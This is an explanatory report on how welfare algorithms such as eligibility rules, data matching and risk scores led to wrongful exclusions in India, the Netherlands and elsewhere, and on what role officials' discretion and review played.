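# Algorithms, welfare officials and wrongful exclusion from benefits

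## What do welfare algorithms do, and where does the official come in?

Welfare algorithms are computer programs that governments use to decide, or help officials decide, who receives public support such as food rations, pensions, childcare subsidies or unemployment pay. Some only do the arithmetic in a benefit rule. Others compare a claimant's records across databases, estimate how likely a claim is to contain a mistake, or draft text for staff. Agencies usually adopt them to save money and staff time, or to catch fraud and error. In India, the Netherlands and Australia, agencies using such programs have cut off, or demanded money back from, large numbers of people who were entitled to support, often while an official was formally responsible for the decision. This raises the question of whether an official who must approve a program's output still exercises any judgement.

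### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for unemployment pay. She fills in a form on the agency's website, where a chatbot may answer her questions. The agency then has to verify who she is, what she used to earn and why the job ended. Clerks used to check this on paper. Adams, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that agencies increasingly link their databases to check eligibility automatically, and in some cases also enrol people automatically.

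Software can sort the documents that welfare agencies still receive. Kela, Finland's social security institution, ran more than 16 million attachments through its document software in 2024 and saved an estimated 38 person-years of work, according to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*. The software recognises and classifies documents such as rental contracts and bank statements, but it does not determine whether anyone gets a benefit.

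The next step is to decide whether she qualifies and for how much. The agency may leave this to an official, a program that applies the rules, or some mixture of the two. If she qualifies, the agency then pays her.

Months later the agency may review the claim, by comparing the claimant's declared earnings with tax records or by ranking all current claims and picking out the suspicious ones. If something looks wrong, it can suspend the payment or demand past payments back with a penalty. Software can also set the order in which claims are reviewed. During the pandemic, Canada fell behind on re-examining unemployment claims. *AI and the Future of Social Protection in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2025) describes a model that predicted the outcome of each recalculation, so that the agency could sort the cases and send fewer of the old ones to an officer.

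Finally, she can appeal. In the United States she generally has a right to notice of the decision, the reasons for it and a hearing before a human officer, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) explain in *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to human oversight of benefits software. They add that agencies often fail to honour these rights when software played a part in the decision.

### Four kinds of software

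Coded eligibility rules are the simplest kind of welfare algorithm. Programmers translate the conditions in a law into if/then steps, so the same facts always give the same answer. In Catalonia, for instance, a program collects a household's data from several authorities and checks whether the household meets the legal conditions for keeping its energy supply when it cannot pay the bill. If the programmers misread the law, everyone in the same circumstances gets the same wrong answer.

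Data matching means comparing records about a person across databases to find discrepancies. For example, an agency may compare the wages a claimant declared with the wages her employer reported to the tax office. A discrepancy is a reason to inquire further, because it may come from a lie, but also from a misspelt name or from databases that count income over different periods.

A risk score is a number that ranks claims by their estimated chance of error or fraud. A statistical model usually produces it from past cases. The score reflects how closely a claim resembles earlier ones that involved error or fraud, and is not evidence that this claimant did anything wrong. The Dutch tax office used such scores to choose which childcare benefit claims to check.

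The newest kind is the large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. The US Department of Health and Human Services listed summarising documents and drafting text among its uses of AI for 2024, according to the OECD. An LLM can also generate a rule that does not exist, worded as fluently as a real one.

Agencies can combine these tools. A mismatch between two databases may raise a claim's risk score, and the claim then goes to an official who reads an LLM's summary of the file. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban treat everything from simple rules to language models together because the dangers overlap: programmers mistranslate a rule, the input data is wrong, and nobody is left who can weigh unusual circumstances. They acknowledge that others would keep plain rule-based programs separate. The distinction hardly matters to a person who loses a pension, but it matters a good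 deal to an official trying to catch the mistake, because she can check a coded rule against the statute, while a risk score gives her nothing comparable to check.

### Four places for the official

A frontline official is a public employee who handles individual claims. Software may give her a score, flag, draft or recommendation, which she weighs with everything else in the file before making the formal decision herself. Such software is usually called decision support. The software may instead produce a complete decision, which she either accepts or overrides, meaning that she decides against the system's output. She may also become involved only after a claimant who has already lost money complains, or not at all.

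In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for finding fraud in unemployment insurance. The legal scholar Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that over two years it generated fraud accusations against more than 40,000 people with no human involved, and the state demanded its money back with penalties of 400 percent. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Among other faults, MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. The difference depends on what the claimant intended, which an official might have found out by asking her.

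The distinction between algorithms that advise and algorithms that propose decisions is less firm in practice than on paper. An official whose job description says she decides with an algorithm's advice may do little more than approve its output when she has a hundred files waiting.

### Two ways to be wrong

Wrongful exclusion means denying, suspending or recovering a benefit that someone was entitled to. Wrongful inclusion means paying a benefit to someone who was not entitled to it. Governments usually automate to reduce wrongful inclusion, and the British accounts help explain why.

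The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to around 24.3 million people. In *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), it estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the year to spring 2026, or 3.2% of spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion, or 0.4%. O'Donnell (2026) reported both figures for the broadcaster GB News, but the headline, *DWP crisis as nearly £10BILLION lost to benefit payment fraud and errors*, left out the underpayments.

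Auditors push in the same direction. The department sorts its errors into four categories, three for overpayments and one for underpayments, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), which did not cover underpayments, reports that successive heads of the audit office had declined to give the accounts a clean opinion for 37 years running. The government has since committed itself to saving £14.6 billion by 2030-31 through case reviews and a new fraud law, according to a *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Even the underpayment figure probably misses many wrongful exclusions, because it measures shortfalls in what the department pays and so leaves out people whose claims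 the department refused outright.

Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, 11 to 15 percent of everything the programme paid out. She objects that agencies aim their fraud detection at ordinary claimants, even though organised criminals with stolen identities did most of the stealing. Before the pandemic, the "fraud" attributed to ordinary claimants was mostly honest error under complicated rules.

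Software can also help people get benefits they are missing out on. Before Catalonia automated its energy checks, more than half of eligible households missed out, by one estimate, largely because of the paperwork. The OECD credits the program with reducing that share but doesn't say by how much. It adds that routine use of AI to reach people who are missing out is not yet common in its member countries.

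### Officials who make policy

Before computers took over much of this work, officials did it with a great deal of discretion, meaning the freedom to weigh the facts of a case and choose among lawful outcomes. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He defines street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, including welfare workers, teachers, police officers and judges.

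Lipsky argued that these officials have too many people to see and too little time to respond to each person as their training tells them to, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Because those habits determine what citizens actually get, they "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature intended. Writing more rules does not solve this, because welfare regulations were already encyclopedic and constantly changing, and officials could only enforce them selectively. Lipsky also doubted that anyone could remove discretion altogether, since some situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format, and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality.

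Officials who act out of compassion for some applicants can be biased against others. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to racially integrate its housing projects by requiring staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees wanted to keep serving the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told those applicants how to qualify as emergencies and found their files, while other applicants' files stayed lost. The rule failed, and Lipsky blamed heavy workloads as much as the staff's preferences, because nobody had time to supervise properly.

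Governments have legitimate reasons to distrust officials' discretion. Eubanks, a political scientist who studies welfare technology, notes that recipients accuse American caseworkers of racial and class bias, while conservative politicians accuse them of inefficiency and of colluding with clients to defraud the taxpayer. Some of the corruption is real. Gilman counts theft by insiders, including caseworkers, as one source of what politicians called welfare fraud. Delay also does harm, because families go without food support while they wait for it.

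Indiana acted on complaints of this kind when it replaced face-to-face caseworkers with online forms and private call centres. Applications soon more than doubled, as a recession and floods hit the state. Documents went missing, and staff closed cases for "failure to cooperate" when applicants missed a phone call. One woman, Sheila Purdue, lost food stamps and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) because she is deaf and could not complete a telephone interview. A caseworker in the room with her would have needed no unusual discretion to see the problem. Eubanks puts the denials over the first three years at more than 700,000, a total that does not separate wrongful denials from correct ones. The state eventually cancelled the contract and brought back in-person decisions alongside the online forms.

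### From the desk to the design

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), two Dutch scholars of public administration, examine what happened to officials' discretion at the Dutch student grants office, where automation worked. The officials originally knew many of their students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department refused a grant to a student he had seen arriving by car.

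The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Printing from a template required standard categories of decision, which in turn required standard information, so automating each step forced the office to formalise the one before it. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the official accepted or rejected it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. Later the students began entering the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

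Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a shift from street-level bureaucracy to screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials work within fixed forms and decision trees, and then to system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles routine cases from beginning to end. They argue that discretion moved to the designers, who had to choose the definitions, settle the meaning of vague terms and decide which databases to connect. For example, the office's designers coded the rules on travel expenses according to a reading of the law that an administrative court rejected. A harsh line of code affects every student in the country rather than one official's caseload, and no student can meet the person who wrote it.

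They did not regard the change as a simple loss, because the software could not look out of the window to see who had come by car. But they worried that it was rigid. When the Dutch system for speeding fines was automated, for example, the law stopped allowing prosecutors to reduce a fine if a driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. They proposed hardship clauses for cases that the code does not fit, and public access to the decision trees.

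Bovens and Zouridis drew their evidence from two high-volume agencies that apply detailed if/then laws, and they left open whether teaching or policing would change in the same way. A footnote in their article cites two other Dutch researchers, Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems (programs that encode legal rules) supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Later researchers call this automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Bovens and Zouridis suggested, based on the footnoted finding, that sharing decisions between officials and machines might be the worst of the three arrangements.

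### What "human in the loop" can mean

Officials and vendors often defend the halfway arrangement by saying that there is a human in the loop. The phrase can mean either that a person is legally responsible for the decision and must answer for it in court, or that a person is able to change it.

In the early 1980s, Dutch grants officers were formally responsible for assessing every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer had produced. The designers who coded the travel rules could alter grants across the country, yet were formally responsible for none of them. Even on appeal, the same person does not always have both the responsibility and the practical power to change a decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight as requiring "actual power to intercede". They report that hearing officers, who can legally reverse a decision, often defer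 to the system or have no means of reaching a different result because the software's criteria have displaced other criteria.

Human approval is nominal review when the person who approves lacks the information, time or authority to change the outcome. A statute can make an official legally responsible for a decision, but her ability to change it depends on practical details, such as whether her screen shows why the system flagged the claim and whether her manager tracks how long she spends finding out.

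## How did eligible people in India lose rations and pensions?

India provides free or subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people. Households collect it at a local ration shop with a ration card, which the state government issues to families it judges poor enough. Officials used to make that judgement by checking documents and visiting homes. Some corrupt officials diverted grain, and some claimants lied about who they were or what they owned. Over the past decade, the central government and several states have therefore turned to software to detect fraud. Eligible people then lost rations or pensions because software linked them to a stranger's property, because a database held false information about them, or because they did not pass a fingerprint check.

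### False matches in Telangana

The southern state of Telangana gives ration cards to families with a yearly income below 150,000 rupees (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in towns. The family must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, and nobody in it may hold a regular job. To check this by computer, the state must link each applicant to their cars, houses and jobs. The records are in separate databases, and the spelling of names and addresses differs between them. One may list "N Radha Murali Krishna" and another "N Radha Muralee Krishna", and a program that looks for identical names will not link the two.

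Telangana uses Samagra Vedika, a system that Posidex Technologies developed in 2016 to help the Hyderabad police profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Indian journalists. The system draws on up to 30 government databases and uses entity resolution, software that predicts whether records with different spellings or addresses belong to the same person.

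Amnesty International, which spent a year trying to audit the system, explains that entity resolution works in three stages. The software first cleans the records and sorts them into groups that might match, a step called blocking. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take too long. Within each group, the software then compares records in pairs and scores their similarity. The state seems to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, though some databases lack some of these. If a pair's score passes a threshold, the software treats the two records as belonging to the same person. Finally, it combines all the linked records into a single profile.

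Samagra Vedika then applies the ration rules to that profile. If the profile contains a car, the system marks the household as ineligible.

If engineers set the matching threshold low, the software will link strangers who have similar names, and if they set it high, it will miss real car owners whose names a clerk misspelt. Amnesty suspects that financial pressure keeps the threshold low, because the state has to show that the system pays for itself by finding ineligible people. Its evidence is circumstantial. In a presentation to the World Bank, the state's IT department discussed the savings first and false accusations of fraud only much later.

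Neither the state nor Posidex has published the code or the data behind their claims about the system. Amnesty planned to run made-up records through EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, but the software cost too much. The state refused the journalists' requests for the source code, saying the company had "rights over" it.

### What officials did when the match was wrong

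Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw until he fell ill with cancer. The couple had been entitled to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. The state cancelled their ration card in 2016, took four years to decide on her application for a new one, and rejected it in 2021, saying the family owned a car. Samagra Vedika had matched Syed Ali with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

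Officials could have stopped this. The state's procedure still required a physical check and allowed officials to overrule Samagra Vedika. They had to supply reasons and evidence to overrule it, but not to follow it. Bee says that nobody came to the house, where they would have seen how the family lived.

With help from a local nonprofit, ASEEM, Bee did the checking that was the officials' job. She got the car's registration number and found its real owner. The officials agreed that the match was wrong but still refused her, saying her family's income was over the limit. The Pulitzer Center reports that it was not. Bee also met other criteria for subsidised grain, as a widow and as a person over 60.

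By the end, the officials had stopped believing the match and had a good reason to reverse the decision, but they found a new reason not to. Automation bias does not quite explain that. Officials in several state departments told a reporter for The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, that they reject anyone the algorithm identifies as rich, because "people lie and hide their wealth" and the algorithm finds what they hide. Officials who think this way will treat a claimant's protest as another lie. The reporter does not name them, and a few conversations cannot establish how common the attitude is, but it fits what happened to Bee.

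SQ Masood, an activist who works for ASEEM, says people used to be able to go to a local official for an explanation and advice, "but now the officials just don't know".

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant at Telangana's IT department, defended Samagra Vedika, saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and had been "opaque and misused and led to corruption". He said that several departments had tested the system on samples in different places and found it highly accurate, and that field checks had improved it further. The state has also said that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases and has corrected most of those errors.

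Ranjan has a point about discretion. Housing staff in Boston, for example, lost some applicants' files and found others. His claims about accuracy are less convincing, because the state has not published the tests and the field checks did not include a visit to Bee's home.

### Counting the wrongly cancelled cards

Masood challenged the cancellations in the state's High Court, which dismissed his petition, so he appealed to the Supreme Court of India. On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court ordered a field verification of every card that Telangana had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. According to the order, there were 1.9 million such cards, and Masood complained that the cardholders never got a hearing. The judges also told the state's chief secretary to explain what field checks, if any, preceded the cancellations. Deccan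 Herald reports that the state's lawyer described the cancellations as part of a nationwide exercise, and that the judges thought the state should have been more cautious.

Telangana received 491,899 applications for re-verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. That rate is not a sound basis for estimating how many of the 1.9 million cancelled cards were wrongly cancelled.

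Only about one application came in for every four cancelled cards. Eligible families had more reason to apply than families that owned a car, so the rate among applicants would be too high an estimate for all cancelled cards. But the count also leaves out eligible families who moved away, never heard about the order or gave up after six years. More than half of the applications were still unprocessed, and there is no sign that the state chose at random which to process first.

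The approvals also depended on who was deciding. In Hyderabad, the office that re-verified 163,000 cards was the one that had rejected them, according to *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified*, a report by the news site Siasat.com. An official there who found a second objection after the first had failed, as happened to Bee, would have made a wrongful exclusion look correct. Family incomes had also changed, so a household could have been ineligible in 2016 and eligible in 2022, or the reverse.

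By the state's own count, more than 15,000 households that had lost their cards, or never got them, were entitled to one, so the re-verification establishes a minimum number of wrongful exclusions. The 7.5 percent figure is not Samagra Vedika's error rate, because the state considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card, according to Deccan Herald, and Masood's lawyer blamed some of the cancellations on wrongly entered identity numbers.

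Sources disagree about how many ration cards Telangana cancelled. Reporting on the same court hearing, Deccan Herald gives 2.1 million and Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks report from Telangana Chief Secretary* gives nearly 2.2 million. The Pulitzer Center counts 1.86 million cancelled cards between 2014 and 2019, plus 142,086 rejected new applications. These add up to about 2 million, so the sources may disagree partly because some count rejected applications as cancellations. The court's figure of 1.9 million seems safest because it is close to the count of cancellations alone.

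In June 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *SM Messages Spark E-KYC Panic* gave a far lower number. According to the right-to-information data it cites, Telangana has cancelled only 411,306 cards since it became a state in 2014. This is hard to believe, because more people than that applied to have their cases re-verified.

Little evidence is available for the period after July 2022. Parasa (2024), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, cites a December 2023 newspaper report that officials had found about 983 cards eligible and restored them. This is probably the count for Medchal district, where the state had cancelled 95,040 cards, because the figure appears in a discussion of that district. If it covers the whole state, most of the 15,471 approved households did not get their cards back.

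Even winning in court did not bring food straight away. Samagra Vedika had also listed the family of Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, as owning a car, though her husband is paralysed in one leg and cannot drive. She had applied for a ration card in 2018. In November 2023 the High Court held that she was eligible, but that she would get a card only when the state next issued new ones. Telangana has since resumed issuing cards. The News Minute's *Telangana CM launches distribution of new ration cards* describes the first batch of 561,000. By June 2026 the present state government had issued more than 1.6 million.

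### Living pensioners recorded as dead

The northern state of Haryana linked its databases through Aadhaar numbers, so it did not have to guess from names. Aadhaar is the identity number India gives its citizens, and it is tied to fingerprints and other biometric data. According to the Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024), data-entry operators in the villages recorded each family's members, ages, bank accounts and Aadhaar numbers. A central system then looked these people up in registers of births and deaths, land, government jobs, electricity use and income tax. Each family received an eight-digit Family ID, which the state made compulsory for all welfare schemes in 2020.

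If the databases did not establish a family's income, someone was supposed to visit. If that also failed, the state estimated the income using what it calls "logic-based artificial intelligence". The civil servant in charge described the result as a "single source of truth", and because it was used that way, a mistake in it could end all of a family's benefits at once.

Dhuli Chand was 102 when his pension of 2,750 rupees ($33) a month stopped because the database listed him as dead. His grandson says the family went to the district offices at least ten times, five of them with Chand, and also complained through the chief minister's website. In September 2022, with the pension still stopped, Chand put on wedding clothes and garlands of banknotes and rode a chariot through the town of Rohtak behind a band, carrying a placard to say he was alive. The authorities restored his pension after the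 procession and a meeting with a local politician.

The officials who met Chand could see that he was alive, so either they could not change the record or they did not dare to. The case of Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, suggests that in some offices they could not. The couple's pensions stopped in March 2022 because they too had been recorded as dead, and in May they submitted a notarised statement that they were alive. By July the Family ID database listed them as alive, but a second government database still listed them as dead. Chander said the district office kept telling him that the mistake was fixed, but each time he found that the village operator's records still listed him as dead. The pensions resumed about six months after they had stopped, after the couple went in person to the office of the district official in charge of the scheme.

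Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, lost her pension because the database listed an income of 600,000 rupees each for her and her nine-year-old granddaughter. The district office wanted an income certificate to correct the entry, and her son had to produce the Family ID to get one.

The state has not said whether the errors came from its operators' data entry or its software's inferences. In August 2023 the chief minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, admitted that the state had stopped the old-age pensions of 63,353 people based on Family ID data and later found 44,050 of them, or 70 percent, to be eligible. He said the government had corrected most of the records. It had begun holding correction camps after Chand's procession made the news and thousands of other people went to the district offices.

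Khattar's 70 percent and Telangana's 7.5 percent are not comparable. Khattar's figure is a share of all the old-age pensions that the state had stopped on this basis, whereas Telangana's covers only people whose applications the state had processed. The 70 percent also does not mean that most of the pensioners Haryana declared dead were alive. Over three years the state stopped paying 277,115 old people and 52,479 widows on the grounds that they were dead, and presumably most of them were.

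As in Haryana, officials in Rajasthan struck living pensioners off as dead or absent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Companies Gain, Elders Lose*, which found that some of them died while waiting for a correction.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Many states also require a household member to scan a fingerprint at the ration shop, where a reader checks it against the Aadhaar database. This is meant to stop shopkeepers from recording fake sales and selling the grain elsewhere. The check can confirm a person's identity but not whether she is poor. It can also fail even when she is poor and is who she says she is, because manual work has worn down her fingerprints, the network is down, or nobody has linked her family's Aadhaar numbers to its ration card.

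In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the change in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The state introduced the fingerprint requirement first in a randomly chosen set of sub-districts and later in the others, across an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. Because the order was random, the researchers could attribute any difference between the two groups to the requirement.

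The requirement alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. The average household received about as much grain as before, with slightly more trouble getting it. But people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10 percent less, although they were as entitled to their grain as anyone else.

The readers also recorded every sale, and in 2017 the state began using those records to decide how much grain to send. Until then it had sent each shop a full allotment every month. Now it subtracted whatever the shop should still have had in stock according to its past sales. Shopkeepers who had already sold that grain on the side ran short, and their customers went without. Theft fell a good deal, but so did the amount of grain that households received. In effect, the state deducted past theft from the shopkeepers' grain, and they passed part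 of the loss on to their customers. The state could have avoided this by writing off the old stock and counting from zero.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. The evidence on the stock deductions is a little weaker than the evidence on the fingerprint readers, because it rests on a natural experiment rather than random assignment. Still, the study is unusual in measuring both the reduction in corruption and the harm to entitled people. Corruption did fall, and most governments cannot show a comparable benefit from their fraud software.

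### Deletions through e-KYC

One member of a household can give a fingerprint at the ration shop for everyone, but India has since pressed each person on a ration card to pass an electronic identity check called e-KYC ("know your customer"). *E-KYC Process* (2024), from the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution, describes it as biometric authentication followed by a comparison of the person's Aadhaar details with those on the ration card. The Tribune's *Centre mandates e-KYC for ration cards every 5 years* reports that the central government now requires the check every five years.

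In December 2024 a member of parliament asked the ministry whether it would reconsider e-KYC, which was reportedly excluding migrants and people whose biometric data did not match. The ministry replied that the process "does not lead to any marginalization" and excludes ineligible people. On the same day another member asked how many ration cards the states had cancelled because of e-KYC. The ministry answered in *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC* (2024) that it had no data, so it had no basis for its first answer.

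A year later the ministry told parliament that states had cancelled 24.9 million ration cards since 2020. The main reasons included e-KYC mismatches, duplicates, deaths and migration, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*. The ministry said it had received no complaints of wrongful deletion. This is weak evidence that no one was wrongly removed, because people who lose a benefit tend to complain to local and state offices, as Bee and Chand did, rather than to a ministry in Delhi.

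States have withheld food to get people to take the e-KYC check. The Week's *Odisha to suspend ration cards of 20.58 lakh people* (2025) describes the eastern state's plan to withhold rice for three months from 2.06 million people who had missed the deadline. The state's minister expected genuine beneficiaries to come to the shops to ask for their rice, where staff could check them and renew their cards. The state would deactivate the cards of those who did not come. A bedridden woman or a labourer working in another state would also stay away, but the plan assumes that anyone who does so is dead or does not need the food. Right to Food campaigners, in The Wire's *Mandatory E-KYC Drive Sparks Panic Among Ration Card Holders, Activists Demand Halt*, said that migrant workers were spending thousands of rupees travelling back to their villages for the check.

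Many people are still at risk of losing their rations. In December 2025, more than 2 million of Punjab's 15.2 million beneficiaries had not completed e-KYC, according to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution's *Aadhaar Based E-KYC* (2025). In Telangana, officials said in June 2026 that there was no deadline and no cause for panic. The next month they set a deadline of 31 July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). The state's ration cards cover 34 million people.

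The central government has also ordered states to disable any ration card that nobody has used for six months. The first large round, of 15.8 million cards, was due to begin in October 2026, with three months for people to reactivate their cards through e-KYC, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* (2026) explains that the government wants to find people who hold a card only to get other benefits, such as public health insurance. Many unused cards probably belong to such people, but a household whose fingerprints fail to scan month after month also buys no grain, and its card could look just as inactive.

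Alongside e-KYC, the central government has been matching data on a far larger scale than Telangana did. It compared the national list of ration beneficiaries with tax, vehicle and company records. It also looked for unusual cases, such as people over 100, and would have flagged Dhuli Chand for his age alone. In total it flagged 85.1 million beneficiaries, and the states have deleted 21.2 million of them, according to the Free Press Journal's *States Eliminate 2.12 Crore Fake PDS Beneficiaries After Centre’s Data Audit*. The headline describes all the deleted people as fake.

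Some matches of this kind are fairly safe. The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026) reports that Delhi cancelled 179,825 cards in July 2026, and that most of the households had a member whose income was above 600,000 rupees a year according to the tax authorities. The limit for a whole family was 120,000 rupees, so a small discrepancy between databases would not make an eligible family look ineligible, but a tax record attached to the wrong person could. In November 2026 the central government was preparing another nationwide removal, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026), after a study found that recipients of free grain included government employees and owners of cars and air conditioners.

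The ministry's dashboard only flags suspicious cases, and states are supposed to verify them on the ground before removing anyone. In the small state of Nagaland, out of 308,904 beneficiaries, officials deleted 23,799 as ineligible and kept two as eligible, according to ministry figures in Eastern Mirror's *23,799 ineligible NFSA beneficiaries removed in Nagaland after verification drive*. The ministry calls this an "action rate" of 7.7 percent, which suggests that officials had not yet settled the other cases. They may have started with the obvious ones, such as people who had died. But given what re-verification found in Telangana and Haryana, two reversals in nearly 24,000 decisions are few enough to raise doubts about how many homes officials visited.

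## What did Dutch officials do with the childcare benefit risk scores?

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed every childcare benefit claim that the tax office's risk model selected, and they decided whether to cut it. Thousands of parents still wrongly lost their benefits. The tax office accused them of fraud and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or marriages. The affair became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

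The office that used the risk scores also investigated whole groups of parents, kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters and applied very harsh recovery rules that the courts accepted for years. These practices harmed parents in different ways, and some had little to do with the model, although people often attribute the affair to an algorithm.

### A benefit paid first and checked later

The benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. About 583,000 households receive it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The state pays up to 96 percent of the cost for poor families and a third for rich ones. It pays in advance, usually before officials have checked anything, and works out the final amount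 afterwards. A parent whose income turned out higher than expected could therefore owe money without having done anything wrong.

The tax office made such debts much larger by reading the law as all-or-nothing. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent paid her share late or incompletely, or the contract lacked a signature, the office could reclaim the whole benefit, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Suppose childcare cost €10,000 and a poor family received €9,600 towards it. If the family paid only €300 of its €400 share, a proportionate correction would be about €100, but under the all-or-nothing reading it would owe €9,600. A rich family that made the same mistake would owe about €3,300, because it had received less.

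Politicians had been pressing for tougher action on fraud since 2011, and a scandal in 2013 added to the pressure. A gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The gang could collect the money because the tax office paid claims before checking them. The tax office introduced both its risk model and its group fraud team that year.

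### How the model ranked claims

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran the risk classification model every month before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. Staff trained the model on past claims they had classed as correct or incorrect, which produced a scorecard that gave points for each of a few dozen indicators. The model added up the points for every new or changed claim and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. A claim had to score on several indicators to rank near the top.

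The indicators included the distance between home and childcare, how many times the applicant had moved house, her debts and the number of people registered at her address, according to the government list *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*.

Another indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreigners can receive the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, so officials deciding claims have a reason to check nationality. But the model treated being foreign as a risk in itself, regardless of whether the applicant had a right to live there, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found discriminatory. The authority could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax office admitted using it since 2013. The office said it dropped the indicator because it had stopped predicting errors, not because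 it was unfair.

According to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, the tax office acknowledged that a low income had also raised the score, and a high income had lowered it, since at least March 2016. The article also mentions dual nationality as a risk indicator, which is wrong for this model because it counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch. The office's fraud investigators did look up second nationalities, which may explain the confusion.

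Only 23 percent of the people the model selected had a partner, compared with 86 percent of all applicants, and those selected received on average more than nine times as much social assistance, according to *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, another government document. This may have an innocent explanation, because the office wanted to prevent large repayments, and poor single parents had to repay more after a mistake because they received more. But as a result, the people least able to cope with a harsh decision faced the strictest checks.

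The number of claims sent to officials is not entirely clear. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that officials received the 100 highest-scoring claims each month, but also that they reviewed, in principle, every claim scoring above 0.8. The office selected about 26,000 childcare claims over the life of the model, or about 325 a month, so the figure of 100 cannot be right for the whole period.

### What the reviewing official saw

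Amnesty International correctly reports that the officials who reviewed these claims got no explanation of the score. Amnesty relied on the data protection authority, which had received this written statement from the tax office: "The handling employee does not know why the system selects a case." Officials knew that a claim was among the riskiest of the month, but not whether the reason was a debt, a long journey to the childcare centre or the applicant's nationality. They therefore could not disregard a bad reason, and they did not know where an error might be.

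When the model selected a new claim, the office withheld payment until an official had finished the review. If a parent had reported a change to an existing claim, the office kept paying the old amount during the review, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's study of its own files. Amnesty is less accurate about these immediate consequences, because it says that the office suspended payments to anyone the model selected.

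An official reviewing a claim that the model had selected could check it against other records, phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to the office. The official could then approve, change or stop the claim. Officials cut or stopped 60 to 70 percent of the selected claims, so a high score did not always lead to a penalty.

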